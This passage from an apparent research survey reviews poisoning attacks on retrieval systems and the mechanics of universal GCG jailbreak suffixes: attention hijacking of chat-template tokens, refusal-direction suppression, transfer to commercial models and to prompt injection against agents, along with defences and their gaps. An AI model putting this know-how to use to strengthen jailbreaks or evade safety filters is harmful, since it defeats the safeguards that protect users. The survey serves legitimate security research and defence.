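One newer defence is to scan the collection for hubs, meaning planted passages that come up for many unrelated queries. But *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) warns that attackers can build hubs around a single concept to evade methods that look for hubs across the whole collection. This is a serious gap because Ben-Tov and Sharif consider concept attacks the most realistic kind. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) instead proposes weakening planted text by embedding fragments of each document separately and averaging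 the results.

Other defences act after the search. *ProGRank* (2026) gives the retrieved passages a second score, meant to push planted ones down the ranking, and can use a substitute model if the real retriever is unavailable. *GuardRAG* (2026) examines the retrieved passages as a group, whereas most earlier defences judged each passage alone. It needs no extra training.

Training a retriever on attack examples has given mixed results. In *RAGuard* (2026), such training improved search quality in a poisoned collection. But when 5% of the collection was poisoned, attacks succeeded more often on the trained model (9.1%) than on the original (6.1%). Some of these tests used only a few dozen queries, so the difference may be due to chance. A collection with 5% planted text is also very different from one with ten planted passages among 8.8 million.

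Ben-Tov and Sharif released GASLITE's code, which gives anyone a working attack on widely used models. They acknowledge that people could misuse it but argue that the benefits outweigh this risk. Users who know about the weakness can decide where to rely on embedding-based search and which sources to let into a collection. Researchers can use the attack to compare models, test defences and study why the weakness exists. Garra and colleagues make a related argument for publishing their identification method. They argue that keeping the retriever secret offers little protection, so designers should defend against the attacks directly instead of relying on secrecy.

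The argument depends on defenders gaining more from the code than attackers, which neither paper measures. Developers can still act on the results of such tests immediately, because retrievers of similar quality can differ greatly in how easily planted passages reach the top. On MS MARCO, E5 and GTR-T5 are almost equally good at ordinary search, but GASLITE's ten passages succeeded for 70% of concept queries on E5 and 45% on GTR-T5.

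## Why some jailbreak suffixes work on many requests

Jailbreak suffixes can work on requests they weren't made for, much as GASLITE's planted passages come up for queries the attacker never saw. When an attacker runs GCG, the standard search for such suffixes, on a single request, the search doesn't select for suffixes that work on other requests, and some of those it finds work on few others. But *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (2024) reported that the best of 50 suffixes made on Meta's Llama-2 worked on 92% of harmful requests.

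*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* examines what distinguishes suffixes that work on many requests. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif posted it in June 2025 and revised it in December. The June version uses 1,200 GCG suffixes and 741 harmful requests. Most of its experiments use Gemma2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters that anyone can download. A few also use small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 families.

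The paper scores each suffix by its universality, the share of a test set's harmful requests on which it succeeds. For example, a suffix that works on 593 of 741 requests has a universality of 80%.

### The route from suffix to answer

The software that runs a chatbot adds chat template tokens around each message. The ones after the user's message are the same in every conversation and mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. In a suffix attack, the model processes the request, then the suffix, then these template tokens, before it begins its answer.

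Attention only reaches back to earlier positions, so the suffix can't change the vectors for the request, which comes before it, but it can change those for the template tokens, which come after it. The suffix can affect the first token of the answer only through these template tokens. Later answer tokens can also attend to the suffix directly.

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif used a technique called attention knockout to block the route through the template tokens. They reran successful jailbreaks while blocking attention from the template tokens to the suffix, and the jailbreaks nearly always failed. Part of this result is unsurprising given the reading order. With the route blocked, the model computes its first token almost as if the suffix weren't there, so it would normally start to refuse. The new finding is that the direct route, which was still open, was almost never enough to reverse the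 refusal.

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif next used activation patching, which means recording the vectors inside a model during one run and copying them into another. They copied the template tokens' vectors from a successful jailbreak into a failed one, and this mostly restored the jailbreak. Some of the effect was again expected, because copying the last template token's vectors more or less copies the first word of the answer. A model can still begin with "Sure" and then refuse, but in most cases the patched model went on to comply, so the state of a few fixed tokens was usually enough to determine the whole answer.

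The paper calls this mechanism "shallow". The two experiments locate it, but they don't explain why some suffixes succeed on far more requests than others, because every working GCG suffix seems to use the same mechanism.

### The dominance score

To compare suffixes, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif measured how much of the information reaching the last template token comes from the suffix. At each layer, the output of attention at that token is a sum of vectors, one contribution from each position the token draws on. The contributions can be grouped by where they come from: the request, the suffix or the rest of the prompt. The dominance score of a group S is

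D(S) = (Y_S · Y) / (Y · Y)

where Y is the whole output and Y_S is the part that comes from S. The dot product counts only what S contributes in the direction of the final output.

Suppose the output is (4, 2), and the suffix contributes (3, 2), the request (0.5, 0) and the rest (0.5, 0). The denominator is 4 × 4 + 2 × 2 = 20. The suffix has a numerator of 3 × 4 + 2 × 2 = 16, so its score is 16 / 20 = 0.8. The request and the rest each have a numerator of 0.5 × 4 = 2 and a score of 2 / 20 = 0.1.

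The scores add up to 1 because the contributions add up to the output. One score can exceed 1 if another part of the prompt contributes in the opposite direction. If the suffix contributed (5, 2) and everything else (−1, 0), the scores would be 1.2 and −0.2. Attention weights alone would be a poorer measure, since a position can receive a large weight and still contribute a very short vector.

GCG suffixes have abnormally high scores, far above those of the rest of the prompt. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif call this hijacking. The model can still answer the request, even though little of it gets through to the last template token, because the suffix has to dominate only at the start of the answer. After that, each new token can draw on the request directly.

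More universal suffixes also tended to be stronger hijackers. The rank correlation between dominance and universality was 0.55 on Gemma2 and 0.62 on Qwen2.5, where 1 means that the two orderings agree exactly and 0 means that they are unrelated. If the data are roughly bell-shaped, the stronger hijacker of two randomly chosen suffixes would be the more universal one about seven times in ten. Squaring the correlations suggests that dominance accounts for roughly 30% of the variation in universality ranks on Gemma2 and 38% on Qwen2.5, so well over half of the variation has other sources.

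When Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif adjusted GCG to favour stronger hijacking, its suffixes became up to five times more universal. This is better evidence than a correlation, which can't show that hijacking causes universality. The effect may depend on the model, however, since a hijacking objective didn't help in the toolbox tests on Gemma 3.

### Pushing the model away from refusal

The dominance score measures only the size of a suffix's contribution, so a harmless string could in principle dominate the last template token without making the model comply. Later work partly addresses this limitation.

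In language models, certain tokens, such as punctuation marks and the marker at the start of a text, receive far more attention from later tokens than their meaning would justify. Researchers call them attention sinks. *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* (2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, found that tokens in jailbreak suffixes tend to become sinks too. Amplifying the influence of these sinks raised attack success by up to 276%, to almost four times the original rate, and weakening it cut success by up to 84%. These figures are maximums, but they are consistent with the knockout experiment, and the study found the pattern across several models and several kinds of suffix attack.

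The study traces the effect to the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues described in 2024. To find it, researchers record the model's internal vectors for sets of harmful and harmless requests, average the vectors for each set, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. Adding this vector to the model's internal state makes the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes refusals of harmful ones less likely. In the attention-sink study, the sink tokens change the model's state along this direction slightly at each layer, until little of the push towards refusal remains.

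Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, used the same direction to study which suffixes carry over to new requests. Suppose the vectors for harmful requests average (3, 1) and those for harmless requests average (1, 1). Subtracting the second from the first gives the refusal direction, (2, 0). A request with the vector (3, 2) has a dot product of 6 with this direction. If adding a suffix moves the vector to (1, 4), the dot product falls to 2. Ball and colleagues call this drop of 4 the suffix push. The vector also moves by 2 at right angles to the refusal direction, and they call this movement the orthogonal shift.

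They made 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-1B. For two larger models, they used one ready-made suffix per request. Suffixes with a bigger push and a bigger orthogonal shift tended to work on more requests. Requests whose vectors initially pointed less strongly in the refusal direction were also easier to jailbreak, whatever the suffix. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others.

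Similarity in meaning between requests, a more obvious explanation, did little to predict whether a suffix made for one would work on another. On Vicuna, the easiest of the four models to jailbreak, requests that were one standard deviation more similar had 1.4 to 1.5 times the odds of a better transfer result. On Llama-2, more similar requests had lower odds by one of the two similarity measures, at 0.86 times.

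These findings fit the hijacking account quite well. A suffix that dominates the last template token can impose the same push on many different requests, because little of each request reaches that token to counteract it. But none of these studies measured dominance, suffix push and orthogonal shift on the same suffixes, so it is unclear how much of the 60% to 70% that dominance leaves unexplained comes from the direction of the push.

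Çakar, Guan and Kehe (2026) found in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* that refusal seems to be spread across the network instead of sitting at one site. This is compatible with the knockout result, since the first token of the answer has to come from the last template token even if many layers contribute to the decision. But it makes repairing one component less likely to secure a model.

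### Suppressing the hijackers

The hijacking paper also uses its finding to build a defence that needs no further training. While the model runs, the defence ranks the contributions that flow from the user's message to the template tokens by how much attention they receive, and scales down the top 1%. It doesn't need to identify the suffix or detect whether the message contains one. It also scales down the strongest contributions from ordinary messages, so it is useful only if the model still handles those messages well.

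On the three models tested, attack success fell from 60% to 9%, 16% and 24%. The models' scores dropped slightly on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and on AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges answers to everyday instructions.

The starting figure of 60% comes from the mix of prompts that Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif chose for the test set, so it doesn't measure how often GCG works on these models. The change is easier to interpret as a share of the attacks that had worked before. If all the remaining successes come from that group, about 15%, 27% and 40% of those attacks still worked with the defence on. On the model with the 40% figure, an attacker with several working suffixes would still have a good chance of getting one through.

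The larger gap in the evidence is that the defence was tested only on attacks fixed in advance. An attacker who knows about the defence could look for suffixes that spread their influence over many moderate contributions, so that scaling down the top 1% removes less of it. It is an open question whether such suffixes exist and how hard they are to find. Before anyone relies on the suppression defence, it needs the kind of adaptive test that Ben-Tov and Sharif ran on the filters against GASLITE.

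A second defence uses the dominance score to detect attacks. Promptfoo's *Universal Suffix Attention Hijack*, an entry in a software company's catalogue of language-model vulnerabilities, describes a filter based on the paper's findings. A developer compares ordinary and adversarial prompts to find the roughly 2% of attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, where the score differs most. The filter then blocks any prompt that scores high on those heads. Unlike suppression, which alters every run, the filter doesn't change the model's answers to other prompts, but a user whose harmless prompt is blocked gets no answer. The entry lists five models, including a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters, and records no independent reproduction of the results.

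Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif present this work as evidence that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, can improve safety in practice. The defence is a fair example, because it came from the knockout experiment and would have been hard to guess from the model's answers alone. The same knowledge also improved the attack. Developers have one advantage, because they can apply the defence to any model they run, while the improved attack needs white-box access to the target or a suffix that transfers from another model.

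### Other jailbreaks and larger models

All the suffixes in the hijacking paper's main data come from GCG. Many other jailbreaks are ordinary prose, such as a role-play that gives the model a character with no rules, and these can succeed without dominating the last template token. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, found that different types of jailbreak change a model's internal representation of harmfulness in different ways. A defence that suppresses hijacking may therefore do little against prose jailbreaks.

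Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, argue from the behaviour of specialised attention heads that a model's internal signals of harm survive jailbreaks in general. Jailbreaks seem mainly to weaken a small set of components that trigger refusal, while others continue to register the request as harmful. For suffixes, part of this is guaranteed, because the model reads text in order and a suffix can't change the vectors computed for the request before it. A monitor that reads the signals of harm could in principle catch both suffixes and prose jailbreaks, whereas a detector based on hijacking would probably miss the prose ones.

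Another limit is the size of the models tested, which had at most eight billion parameters in the June 2025 version. Çakar and colleagues found that larger models resisted suffix attacks when the attacker's computing budget was limited, though a bigger budget might change that. GCG helps an outsider attack a model on a company's own servers only if a suffix made using another model also works on it.

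Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, tested GCG strings in prompt injection, where an attacker hides an instruction in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, to make the agent do something its user didn't ask for. They made strings on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, then took the ones that worked on it and tried them on seven other models. The table gives success rates for strings made for one task and for strings made to work on many.

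| Model | One task | Many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, with extended reasoning | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

The strings kept much of their effect on other Qwen models, even one almost 60 times as large, but lost nearly all of it on models outside that family, so a difference in size alone doesn't explain the failures. The strings are only loosely comparable to jailbreaks, because the hidden instructions were often for ordinary actions, such as sending an email, which models are less strongly trained to refuse.

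Readable attacks did better against GPT-5. When Hofer and colleagues had a language model write and refine the injections, about 5% of attempts succeeded. With the version meant to work on many tasks, 30% of the tasks had at least one success in four independent runs.

*Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* provides older evidence that suffixes optimised on open models can also work on commercial ones. Its attack directly targets the model's refusal mechanism. A fuller version succeeded on 73% of test requests on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and 43% on its reasoning model o1-mini. Both models date from 2024 and, like those Hofer and colleagues tested, have since been replaced. The contrast with the low figures for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests that poor transfer is partly a weakness of standard GCG, so a suffix aimed at refusal itself might have done better on those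 two models.
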